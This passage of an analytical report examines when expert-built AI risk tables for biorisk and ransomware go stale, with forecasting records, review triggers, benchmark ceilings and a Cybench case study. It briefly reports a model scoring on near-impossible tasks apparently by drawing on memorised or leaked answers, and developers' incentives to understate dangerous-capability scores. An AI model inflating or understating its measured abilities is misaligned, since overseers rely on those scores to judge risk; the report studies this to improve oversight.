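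*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and capabilities surge, predicted faster progress for its first year than occurred. It is a weaker test than a survey because a scenario describes one path, which its authors may not consider the most likely. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, a co-author, has put his own median date for artificial general intelligence at around 2031. On Metaculus, the median dates for general AI also moved later during 2025. These shifts show that forecasters can overreact to fast progress and then move their dates back out, but nobody can score the dates until the event happens.

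### Whether the misses were selected

People remember the 12.7% for MATH much better than the 40% for FrontierMath. One way to reduce this bias is to count only sets of forecasts whose organisers published every result, such as the first round of Steinhardt's contest and the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey. In those two sets, AI did better than forecast in seven of nine cases. If results were equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast, seven or more out of nine would happen 9% of the time. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so the nine cases are weaker evidence than nine independent ones. The errors are more lopsided in size, since forecasts were 38 points too low on MATH and 20 too low on Cybench, but seven too high on SWE-bench Verified.

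Another bias remains even when reporting is complete. If a panel forecasts that the best score in 2030 will be 33%, a single higher score the following week would be enough to show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can know that it was too high until 2030. Nearly all the known errors in any set of such forecasts will therefore be underestimates at first.

In the biorisk study, AI had passed one of the thirteen milestones, and probably a second, by the time the institute published, while most of the experts' median dates lay between 2030 and 2040. None of the other eleven could yet have turned out late. Suppose the experts were well calibrated and gave each milestone an illustrative 5% chance of being passed that soon. Two or more of the thirteen would then be passed that soon about 14% of the time if the milestones were independent, and more often if one advance in AI could lead to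 several being passed. The early result is therefore weaker evidence against the panel's forecasts as a whole than against the one forecast that is widely quoted.

Some apparent misses are also less clear when scored. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 forecasters in 2025, made new predictions in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her forecast of the 50% time horizon for software already seemed clearly too conservative. She had also concluded that AI had beaten her prediction about getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she scored it, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

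Even after all these discounts, forecasts of benchmark scores have probably tended to be too low, though the typical error is much smaller than the famous errors.

### From a wrong date to a wrong probability

Even if a panel places every row of its table too far in the future, its conditional probabilities could be too low, too high or about right. Which is likely depends on why the panel got the dates wrong.

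The experts may have underrated AI in general. Someone who thinks language models are bad at biology will expect them to pass a virology test late, and may also expect little help from a model that does pass. In a possible example from the 2025 survey, the median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. For people who reason this way, a model passing the test earlier than they expected is a sign that their conditional probability is too low.

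The experts may instead have overrated the test. If questions about failed experiments are easier for a language model than they supposed, a model can pass while being less useful in a laboratory than they imagined. In that case, early arrival suggests that 1.5% is too high. A later trial gives this explanation some support. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete a set of laboratory tasks, but only about 5% did.

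The experts may also have counted on years of defensive preparation, as in the earlier example of small firms. In the biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies had also introduced safeguards against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An expert who assumed those protections without saying so could therefore give an estimate about a third as high as that of an expert who didn't assume them.

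In that study, however, the organisers had largely ruled this out by giving the condition a date. They asked for the risk in 2028 if AI achieved the test result in the first quarter of 2026. An expert who expected the result in 2032 still had to picture it in 2026, with the defences that would exist by then. AI achieved the result about a year before the date in the question, which gave both defenders and attackers more time than the experts had to assume.

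Experts may also think less carefully about rows they don't expect anyone to read, and there are hints of this in two studies. In the 2025 survey, some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates as the theoretical maximum, probably because they never considered that there was one. In the biorisk study, several different capabilities raised the median risk by a similar amount. The experts could have been reacting each time to the general idea that something dangerous had happened, or they could equally have seen the same bottleneck behind every scenario. Their written reasons would help show which. If the reasoning for a remote row is one vague sentence, the owner should distrust that row from the start, and a shorter validity period for the whole table wouldn't make it more reliable.

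The 2022 tournament allows a rough check on whether people who forecast badly also hold distinctive views about risk. If people who made worse near-term forecasts also tended to err in one direction on risk, the more accurate forecasters should have given noticeably different risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term existential risk. This evidence is limited because participants differed little in accuracy and the risk estimates were unconditional and covered the period to 2100. Still, it gives a table's owner little reason to raise or lower a panel's probabilities because of its record on dates.

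### Adjusting the period

An owner who still believes that tables go stale faster than assumed can replace the original rate, $h$, with a higher estimate, $kh$, in the two formulas. This divides the cost-minimising period by $\sqrt{k}$ and the period under the cap by $k$. The table below uses the same illustrative inputs as before, including an $h$ of 1/12 a month.

| Illustration | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 1.7 | $k$ = 4 |
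| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period under the cost rule | 3.5 months | 2.7 months | 1.7 months |
| Period under the 10% cap | 38 days | 23 days | 10 days |
| Chance that a 3.5-month table is stale on its last day | 25% | 39% | 68% |

When $k$ is 4, the cap requires a new panel every ten days, which is impossible with an eight-week lead time. The cost rule gives an interval of 1.7 months, or about 2.2 without the approximation, so panels would have to follow one another almost without a break.

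Shortening the period also saves little. If the owner keeps the 3.5-month interval when $k$ is really 4, panels and stale months together cost an average of about $11,000 a month. The best possible interval reduces that to about $10,400. Faster staleness roughly doubles the cost from about $5,500 whatever interval the owner chooses. Halving the price of a panel would save about $2,800 a month, over four times as much as correcting the interval.

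Choosing $k$ is harder. Because $k$ compares two rates of going stale, it can't be taken from the size of a missed date, which compares two waiting times for one test score. A panel can be very wrong about when AI will reach a score without its table being stale. In the biorisk study, the experts expected to wait at least 60 months and AI reached the mark after about two, a ratio of 30. Using that ratio as $k$ would cut the 10% cap from 38 days to little more than one. If o3 had matched the virologists the day after the survey closed, the ratio would have been about 1,800 and the permitted period an unworkable half an hour.

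AISI's revision is a better starting point because it concerns a rate. The fall from 8 months to 4.7 means that AI was moving up the scale of task lengths 1.7 times as fast as first estimated. In the malware table, going from the 123-minute row to the 330-minute row takes 1.4 doublings, which is about 11 months at the old rate and under seven at the new one. (This is an illustration, since a time horizon and a hardest solved task are different measures.)

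Only some kinds of staleness speed up with AI, however. A ransomware survey goes out of date at its own pace, and so does a list of attack steps. If a share $w$ of the original staleness rate depends on the speed of AI progress, and that speed is $r$ times what the owner assumed, then

$$k=1+w(r-1).$$

With $w$ at one half and $r$ at 1.7, $k$ is 1.35, and the cost rule shortens the period from 3.5 months to 3.0. For $k$ to reach 4 with the same $w$, AI would have to progress seven times as fast as assumed, with a doubling time of about five weeks instead of eight months. None of the estimates from AISI, METR or Lyptus is nearly that short. A larger $k$ would need a more abrupt mechanism, such as defenders reacting suddenly once models pass a certain level.

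An owner can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who chose $h$ in 2026, after reading about MATH, the virology test and the faster cyber trend, has probably already allowed for fast progress, so multiplying $h$ by $k$ would adjust for it again.

The closest measure of how fast experts' judgements change comes from a question asked twice. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The average among experts who answered both times rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters by 0.39. Of all those who answered twice, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If an estimate that moves by more than one level counts as stale, 26% in nine months implies an $h$ of about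 1/30 a month, well below the 1/12 assumed here. Much of that movement is probably ordinary inconsistency, since it went in both directions.

This is weak evidence about a risk table, because the question was about AI's general importance and the answers may have moved slowly only because people dislike changing their minds. The method is right, though. To estimate $k$ for a particular table, its owner would have to ask the experts the old conditional questions again, with the date fixed, and count how many answers had crossed a threshold that matters to a decision.

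## Choosing events that force a review

An event trigger can end a table's use on the day something changes, but only if the owner has written down beforehand what counts as a change. "We will update the table if AI improves significantly" is too vague to be a trigger, because two people can look at the same new model and disagree about whether the condition has been met. One of them may also want to release the model, which could bias their judgment.

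### Writing a trigger

A usable trigger specifies a quantity, a threshold, the measurement that counts, the person who watches it and the action it forces. For the malware table, it might read: "If a model on public release solves Frog WAF in at least 19 of 20 runs by an evaluator independent of its developer, the table's analyst must suspend the top row within five working days and start a new panel." Requiring 19 successes fits SaferAI's 90% standard for solving a task and prevents one lucky run from starting an eight-week project. Without a deadline, the analyst can spend a month deciding whether the result is real.

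The thresholds below are illustrations, and an owner would have to fit them to the decision that the table supports.

| Event | Example of a threshold | Measurement that counts | Who watches | First action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | 90% of the real ceiling | A repeated run by an outside evaluator | The table's analyst | Start a panel |
| New model release | Any flagship model from five named developers | The developer's announcement | The table's analyst | Test the model within two weeks |
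| Incident | One confirmed attack by a route missing from the model | A report from the victim, an insurer or the police | A security firm under contract | Ask three of the experts |
| Trial result | 30 successes in 40 attempts, against an estimate of 60% | A trial with a plan that predates its results | The trial team | Re-elicit that factor |
| Changed defences | Small firms' median patching time halves or doubles | The same survey every quarter | An insurer | Ask the experts who mentioned patching |
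| Benchmark correction or withdrawal | Changes to 5% of tasks, or to any task that defines a row | The maintainer's changelog | The table's analyst | Suspend the column and rescore older models |

A new release should trigger a test rather than a panel, because a release alone doesn't show that the table is wrong. If five developers each release a flagship model every three months, requiring a panel for each release would mean 20 panels a year at a cost of $200,000, with several running at once.

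Incidents are the easiest events to overrate. The ransomware model's baseline already implies about 128 successful attacks a year, so one more attack is consistent with the table, however much attention it gets. A single incident is informative when it involves something the model left out, such as gangs that skip encryption. Otherwise the table's owner needs a source that counts attacks consistently, and its count will lag behind the attacks.

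Changes in defences are the trigger most likely to be forgotten. Most of the other events push risk estimates up, so an owner who watches only for those will keep revising the table upwards, even if firms are patching faster than the experts assumed. The trigger for defences should therefore prompt a review when they are stronger than expected as well as when they are weaker.

### How much warning a score must give

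Benchmark scores are the easiest of these quantities to watch, and they give some warning before they pass the table's last row. Suppose the owner wants a new table ready before the leading score reaches 95% of the benchmark's ceiling. A panel takes about eight weeks, and the owner may need another month to confirm the score, find the money and recruit experts, so the trigger must fire about three months before then.

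Scores tend to climb slowly near both ends of the scale and quickly in the middle, so a straight line is a poor guide. The odds are steadier. If $f$ is the score as a fraction of the ceiling, the odds are $f/(1-f)$, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Assume that the logarithm of the odds rises by a constant $b$ a month. The odds at 95% are 19 to 1, so with a lead time of $L$ months the trigger belongs at

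$$f^*=\frac{19e^{-bL}}{1+19e^{-bL}}.$$

When a benchmark score climbs from 20% to 80%, its odds increase 16-fold. If that takes 12 months, the odds double every three months, so a trigger meant to fire three months before the score reaches 95% has to be set at odds of 9.5 to 1, a score of about 90%. If the climb takes four months, the odds grow eightfold in three months, and the trigger has to be set at 2.4 to 1, or about 70%.

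The formula treats the score as rising every day, but the leading score changes only when a developer releases a model. If releases come every three months, a model can fall just short of the trigger and the next score will not arrive for another three months. The owner can allow for this by adding the gap between releases to the lead time.

| Time to climb from 20% to 80% | Trigger for 3 months' warning | Trigger if releases are also 3 months apart |
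| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 90% | 83% |
| 8 months | 87% | 70% |
| 4 months | 70% | 23% |

A trigger at 23% fires almost as soon as benchmark scores start to rise, so the scores rise too fast for the benchmark to be a useful indicator for a table that takes three months to replace. The table's owner needs a harder test or an expert panel on standby.

Even a well-placed trigger can fail if progress comes in one jump. When Minerva raised the best MATH score from 6.9% to 50.3%, the odds of a correct answer grew almost fourteenfold in a single day. The slowest benchmark in the table above would take about 11 months to grow that much. The owner should also recalculate $b$ after each release, since a threshold set during a slow year will be too high if progress speeds up.

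### Finding the real ceiling

All these thresholds are fractions of the ceiling, which may be well below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 500 software bugs for a model to fix. OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve 138 of the tasks over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each of those. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions failed.

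If no model can pass those 82 tasks on merit, the highest score a model can reach through skill alone is 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which was 19 points below 100% but already 97% of the score reachable through skill.

The wrong ceiling also distorts the estimate of speed. The leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With a ceiling of 100%, $b$ is about 0.06 a month and progress seems to have nearly stopped, but with a ceiling of 83.6%, $b$ is about 0.21, close to the pace of the 12-month benchmark above. At that higher rate, a trigger meant to give three months' warning should be set at 91% of the ceiling, which is a raw score of 76%. The leading score probably passed that mark about five months before OpenAI published its audit, although this could only be worked out in hindsight because nobody knew the ceiling until someone checked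 the tasks.

A table's owner can check the ceiling with less work by sampling the tasks that the leading model fails. Suppose it fails 100 of 500, and engineers examine 30 of those tasks and find that 15 are faulty. The estimated ceiling is then 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 87% to 93%. This estimate is precise enough to show that a trigger set at a raw score of 95% is useless, because the whole interval is below 95%.

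A model that has memorised answers can score above the estimated ceiling. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points on this test, that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for the software it was repairing. If a leading score rises above the estimated ceiling, either the estimate is wrong or the model has seen the answers, and both are grounds for suspending the indicator.

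OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also switched to SWE-bench Pro because models were nearing the ceiling of earlier benchmarks, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an automated check with human oversight classified 27.4% of the tasks as broken and engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks put the figure at 34.1%.

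Simple subtraction fails here because it would put the ceiling at 73% or 66%, below a score that a model had already achieved. This is partly because weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, help models by letting incomplete fixes pass. But leaving those tasks out of the subtraction still gives a ceiling of only about 75%. Models must be passing many of the other broken tasks too, perhaps by guessing what an unfair test requires or by remembering the original fix.

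A better estimate of the ceiling subtracts only faulty tasks that no model has ever passed. This requires results for each task, which an outside owner may have to request. The estimated ceiling can determine whether a trigger has fired. If the ceiling on SWE-bench Pro is 100%, the eight-month climb in scores implies that a trigger giving three months' warning should be set at 88%, which the best score of 80.3% hasn't reached. If the ceiling is 90%, the same data imply a trigger at 85% of the ceiling, and the trigger has already fired because the best score is 89% of the ceiling.

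Correcting a benchmark can take weeks, as it did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones across the whole benchmark, which is 42% of the original 350. The hardest tier, which a table's top rows would depend on, lost seven of its 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists another 12 as corrected.

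For that month, an owner would have known that the scores were too low but not by how much. If a third of the problems had no reachable answer, FrontierMath's score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 was about 61% of the highest achievable score. For a benchmark that takes 12 months to climb from 20% to 80%, that difference equals 3.6 months of progress, which is longer than the entire lead time. A sensible rule is to calculate the score both ways and use the higher one until the corrected version arrives.

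The correction also raises scores without any change in the models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary, reports that scores went up and rankings stayed broadly similar. When rankings hold, the owner doesn't need a new panel. An analyst can take the models that existed when the experts met, run them on the corrected test, and move the row boundaries to match. But if the correction removes a task that defines a row, the experts' answers for that row no longer refer to anything, and someone has to ask the experts again.

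### When the leading models bunch together

An owner who can't audit the tasks can look for a different sign of a ceiling, which is that the best models all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the scores of the best model and the fifth best, $s_1$ and $s_5$, and divide the gap by its approximate standard error:

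$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

The saturation index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is comparatively large. The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the usual $n$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison.

Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. Larger tests had lower scores. Older tests tended to score higher, but the simple trend was weak. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. Only four of the 60 kept their test questions secret, and this made no visible difference, so an owner can't count on a private test set to extend a table's life.

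The index is awkward as a trigger because a change to its formula can move it from high to low. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model scores 80% and the fifth 75%. The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ and gives a high index of 0.87, but with $n$ instead, the same scores give a low one of 0.06. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this change on their own data, the order of the benchmarks barely moved, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five classes. An owner who wants to use the index needs to commit to a formula in advance, or someone will later find a version that hasn't fired.

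The index can also be high when all five models are stuck at 10%. The researchers call this stagnation, and it doesn't mean that the table has run out of rows. A misleadingly low index is worse for a table of risks. If the best model scores 97% and the fifth 60%, the index is practically zero, even though the best model has almost nothing left to solve and an attacker needs only that model. The index is useful as a prompt to audit the ceiling, but the fraction of the ceiling should remain the trigger.

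### Why a good trigger beats a date

Engineers face a similar choice when a sensor reports to a distant computer. The sensor can send readings at fixed times, or only when the reading has moved far enough from the last one sent. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) showed that the second method works better for some simple systems. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) credits that paper with the first analysis of this kind.

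The standard result is for a random walk, which is equally likely to move up or down at each moment, whatever it did before. Let $X$ be how far the right answer has drifted since the last panel, and let its variance grow by $\sigma^2$ a month. With a new panel every $T$ months, the mean squared error grows from zero to $\sigma^2T$, so it averages $\sigma^2T/2$.

Now renew the table whenever the drift reaches $a$ in either direction. A random walk takes $a^2/\sigma^2$ months on average to get that far, so $a=\sigma\sqrt T$ gives the same average number of panels. Every period starts at zero drift and ends at one of the thresholds. The share of time that the walk spends near a value $x$ falls in a straight line from the centre to the thresholds, with density $(a-|x|)/a^2$. The mean squared error is therefore

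$$\int_{-a}^{a}x^2\,\frac{a-|x|}{a^2}\,dx=\frac{a^2}{6}=\frac{\sigma^2T}{6},$$

one third of the error with fixed dates. Suppose a 55% estimate typically drifts by three points in a month and the owner can afford a panel every four months. Fixed dates give a typical error of 4.2 points. A trigger at six points of drift gives 2.4 points for the same money, because it spends no panels on quiet periods.

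The advantage shrinks when panels take time to finish. *Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over a Channel with Random Delay* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) derives the one-third ratio for delays close to zero and shows that a delay adds the same amount to the error under both rules. Its formulas give a ratio of 0.56 for a 12-month average interval and a three-month lead time, and about 0.72 for the 3.5-month interval and eight-week panel used earlier. The same analysis shows that starting a new sample while the last one is still on its way never helps. For a table's owner, this suggests giving news that arrives during an elicitation to the panel already at work.

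### What happens when the trigger watches a proxy

The owner cannot see how far the right answer has drifted, although all of this assumes they can. If they could, they would not need a panel. They see a benchmark score, a patching survey or a count of insurance claims, and each is only loosely connected to what well-informed experts would now say.

The derivation extends to this case. Suppose the proxy is also a random walk and its movements have a correlation of $\rho$ with those of the right answer. If the owner renews the table when the proxy crosses its threshold, the error relative to fixed dates is

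$$\frac{5-4\rho^2}{3}.$$

With a perfect proxy, the error is one third of what it would be with fixed dates, as before. It rises to 0.59 of the fixed-date error at a correlation of 0.9 and equals it at about 0.71. At a correlation of 0.5 the error is a third larger than with fixed dates, and with an unrelated proxy it is two thirds larger. A bad trigger does worse than fixed dates because it spaces reviews unevenly, and the table can become badly out of date during very long gaps in which the proxy changes little.

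Nobody has measured this correlation for a table of AI risks. It probably depends on which kind of staleness the owner worries about. If the owner worries that models will outscore the top row, the benchmark score measures this directly, and a trigger is clearly better than a date. If the owner worries that the probabilities in the rows are wrong, the score may have very little to do with the error, as with o3 and the virology test, and a controlled trial is a much closer proxy.

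Triggers can also lose their advantage over fixed dates when many are used at once. Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, studied independent random walks that all reset when any one crosses its threshold. With few walks, triggers did clearly better than fixed dates at the same average rate of resets. In their simulations the advantage disappeared between 30 and 55 walks, and they proved that fixed dates do better for any large enough group, whatever the threshold.

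If each of the ransomware panel's 50 estimates had its own trigger and any of them forced a complete new panel, expiry dates would do as well as triggers or better. This comparison is loose because estimates in the same column tend to move together, which makes them equivalent to fewer than 50 independent estimates. It is still a reason to renew only the column whose trigger fired, or to use one trigger on the total.

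### False alarms and missed events

A model whose true success rate is just below a trigger can reach it by luck. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the trigger is at 83% and a model's true success rate is 80%. It will score 83 or more about 27% of the time. If five equally good models take the test with independent luck, at least one will reach the trigger 79% of the time. Requiring the same model to reach it again in a second run cuts this to about 32%. In practice the reduction is smaller, because a model that happens to be better at these particular tasks than at similar ones will have the same advantage in the second run.

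Using several triggers produces more false alarms than using one. If five independent triggers each have a 5% chance of firing in a month when nothing has changed, at least one will fire in about 23% of such months. This is tolerable if the first response is cheap. Consulting three of the experts for $1,000 after each false alarm would cost about $230 a month on average, compared with $2,300 a month for convening the full panel each time. It therefore makes sense to have an amber zone, like the one in the Basel exception counts, in which a trigger prompts only the smaller consultation. This would not be enough for a model that goes beyond the table's top row, because consultation can't add the missing rows.

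Missed events do more harm, because nobody notices them. Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022), in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus*, report that when messages are lost on a heavily used network, event-triggered control can lose its advantage and do worse than a fixed schedule with the same average number of messages. Scheduled messages can be lost too, but the next one comes at a known time, whereas the next event after a missed one may not come for months.

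An expiry date limits how long a stale table stays in use. With a 3.5-month expiry and no triggers, a table that goes stale stays in use for about 1.8 months on average. If triggers catch 70% of such cases and suspend the table the same day, the average falls to about half a month. The other 30% stay in use until the expiry date.

The owner can also check how reliably the analyst notices relevant events. Once a quarter, someone outside the project could pick a recent release or incident and ask when the analyst heard of it and what happened next. Knowing how often the analyst misses events helps the owner judge whether an empty log means that nothing relevant happened.

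### Who gains from a late trigger

The developers who release the models also supply many of the scores that triggers depend on. On an ordinary coding test, a developer wants to publish a high score. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) identifies 57 weaknesses across 26 benchmarks, including that developers can run a test as often as they like. Repeated runs can raise the score, which if anything makes triggers fire early. On a test of hacking or virology, a high score can lead to restrictions, delay and bad publicity, so a company that wants to release its model gains from a modest result or none. An owner should therefore be readier to trust a developer's score on a coding test than on a test that decides the row in a risk table.

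A developer may have good reasons to stop publishing a score, as OpenAI did when it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. Any trigger that relied on developers' published scores for that test would then have stopped working, just as leading models neared the test's ceiling. The owner could prevent this by counting a missing score as a crossing of the threshold, as the Basel Committee does with missing data. Before applying this rule, the owner could allow, say, 30 days from a major model's release for an independent test.

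Scores from unreleased models would help even more. If developers reported their results in confidence three months before release, the owner would no longer need the allowance for gaps between models. For the 12-month benchmark, the trigger could return from 83% to 90%, so fewer panels would be convened too early. A developer might agree to this so that the table doesn't lapse in the week its model launches.

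An interested party can also delay a review through its choice of ceiling. A company that insists on a ceiling of 100% makes its model look further from saturation than it is. Even careful organisations often have conflicts of interest here. OpenAI carried out both SWE-bench audits while competing on the same leaderboards, and it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In both audits it criticised benchmarks it had helped to create or promote, which counts in the audits' favour. An owner should still get a second opinion on any ceiling that decides whether a trigger has fired.

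The simplest protection is to set the threshold, the ceiling and the formula before anyone knows the next model's score, and to publish them with the table. A developer can then argue that 83% is too low, but only before it knows which figure would benefit it.

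## Testing expiry rules on the Cybench cyber-risk tables

SaferAI's cyber tables are a useful test of these rules because Cybench went from hard to saturated in about a year. SaferAI published the malware table, its pilot, in March 2025 and the nine full models in December 2025. Cybench defines every row of the pilot and is the indicator for about half of the factors in the full ransomware model.

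### Cybench scores from release to saturation

The benchmark's public leaderboard provides the early scores, and TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense* page reproduces them with each model's release date. The later scores come from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models.

| Date | Event | Cybench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | 13% |
| June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% |
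| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% |
| March 2025 | SaferAI publishes the pilot table | – |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 | 38% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% (leaderboard) or 60% (Anthropic) |
| October 2025 | SaferAI runs the last simulations for the full models | – |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% (Anthropic) |
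| December 2025 | SaferAI publishes the full models | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% (Anthropic) |

Anthropic's percentages are average success rates on a single attempt, and none covers all 40 tasks. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives 82% on 39 tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives 93% on 37 tasks, and the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model released on 17 February, gives 90%, also on 37. With 30 attempts at each task, both 2026 models solved all 37, so the highest achievable score on this set is 100%.

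In the February 2026 Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic called Cybench saturated and said that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". It added that it had expected this from the trend in scores. The comparison below uses the card's date as the date of saturation.

### Five rules applied to two tables

The combined rule ends a table's use on a fixed date or when a trigger fires, whichever comes first. If the date falls in month $D$, the trigger fires in month $K$ and the benchmark saturates in month $S$, the number of months of use after saturation is

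$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(D,K)-S\bigr).$$

The table below counts calendar periods from publication and uses the scores in Anthropic's cards as they first appeared.

| Rule | Pilot of March 2025: ends | Months used after saturation | Full models of December 2025: ends | Months used after saturation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | March 2026 | about 1 | December 2026 | about 10 |
| 6 months | September 2025 | 0 | June 2026 | about 4 |
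| 80% of ceiling | November 2025 | 0 | November 2025, before publication | 0 |
| 90% of ceiling | February 2026 | 0 | February 2026 | 0 |
| 6 months or 80%, whichever is first | September 2025 | 0 | November 2025, before publication | 0 |

The 12-month rule does badly for the full models. In October 2026 the tables would not yet have expired, eight months after Anthropic stopped finding the benchmark informative. Counting from the October 2025 simulations instead of publication would make the tables expire sooner, but still about eight months late under the 12-month rule and two months late under the 6-month rule.

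The same two rules look much better on the pilot, only because SaferAI published it nine months earlier. The combined rule retires the pilot on its expiry date and the full models when the trigger fires. The main argument for combining the rules is that an owner can't know in advance whether the date or the trigger will come first.

However, the combined rule can never do worse than either of its parts by this measure, and a rule that retired every table after a day would get a perfect score. The owner therefore also has to count the useful life that a rule gives up. On the pilot, the 6-month rule and the combined rule each retire the table about five months before saturation, while the 80% trigger retires it about two months before. On the full models, the 80% trigger gives up the whole two months between publication and saturation.

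The 90% trigger produced no overrun and no lost life, but it gave no warning because the model that set it off also saturated the benchmark. An eight-week panel starting that day would have finished in April 2026, leaving the owner without a valid table until then.

The 80% trigger gave a little more time. Opus 4.5's card was public by 24 November and Opus 4.6's by 6 February, about ten and a half weeks later. A panel that started immediately would have finished with two and a half weeks to spare, but with an extra month of preparation it would have finished about two weeks late.

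Withdrawing the full models in November would still have been a mistake, because they had rows for scores above 80% that nobody had used yet. A better combined rule would use the 80% trigger to start work on a replacement and put a warning on the table, and would end the table's use at 90% or on the expiry date.

### Which score counts

The firing date of the 80% trigger depends on whose score the owner reads.

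| Source | Relevant scores | When an 80% trigger fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 (39 tasks) | Opus 4.5: 82% | November 2025 |
| Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 (37 tasks) | Opus 4.5: 79%; Opus 4.6: 93% | February 2026 |
| Public leaderboard, copied by TakeoverBench (40 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5: 55% | Not within six months of Sonnet 4.5's release |

Anthropic gave two scores for Opus 4.5, 82% on 39 tasks and 79% on 37 tasks, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The change in the task set probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because removing two tasks that the model always solved would lower the average only to 81%. Unless the 37 tasks included one that was missing from the 39, Anthropic must have rerun or rescored the test as well.

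A web page titled *Cybench*, which summarises Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a third set of figures. It lists 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6, and describes these as single-attempt rates on 35 tasks. They don't match the cards Anthropic published with those models. Again, the smaller task set can't fully explain the difference. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed two of the 37 tasks every time, removing them would raise its score from 93% only to about 98%. The actual increase would be smaller, because its card shows that it solved every task at least once.

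The leaderboard causes the opposite problem. Its top score was still 55% six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, though Anthropic had by then reported 93% for a newer model. An owner who relied on the leaderboard would have concluded that models could still improve a lot on the benchmark.

An 80% trigger for Cybench therefore has to specify the evaluator, the tasks, the number of attempts and what happens if the evaluator later revises a score. The simplest policy is to act on the first published figure, even if a later one is lower. Under that policy, the trigger fires in November and the revision to 79% does not cancel it.

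Murray and colleagues define capability by the hardest task that an AI system completes in a single attempt, so a score from 30 attempts doesn't fit their table. But a criminal gang can often try more than once.

An average score also isn't enough to identify the right row. A model that averages 93% on 37 tasks might succeed 93% of the time on each, or it might always solve 34 of them and solve each of the other three about one time in seven. The model would meet SaferAI's 90% standard on the hardest task only in the first case, so the owner needs results for each task.

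When sources disagree, the owner can spread probability across several rows, because the software model behind the tables accepts a probability for each capability level. In December 2025, for example, a user could have put some weight on the 55% row and some on higher rows to see how much the disagreement affected the total.

### The row for full scores

Users of the full models still have an estimate after saturation, because Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level is a model that can solve the Cybench task Labyrinth Linguist, which they matched to Sonnet 4.5's score of 55%. The "saturated" level is a model that reliably solves everything, up to the task Randsubware. Users who want an estimate for Opus 4.6 can use the saturated level, at least for the factors that depend on Cybench.

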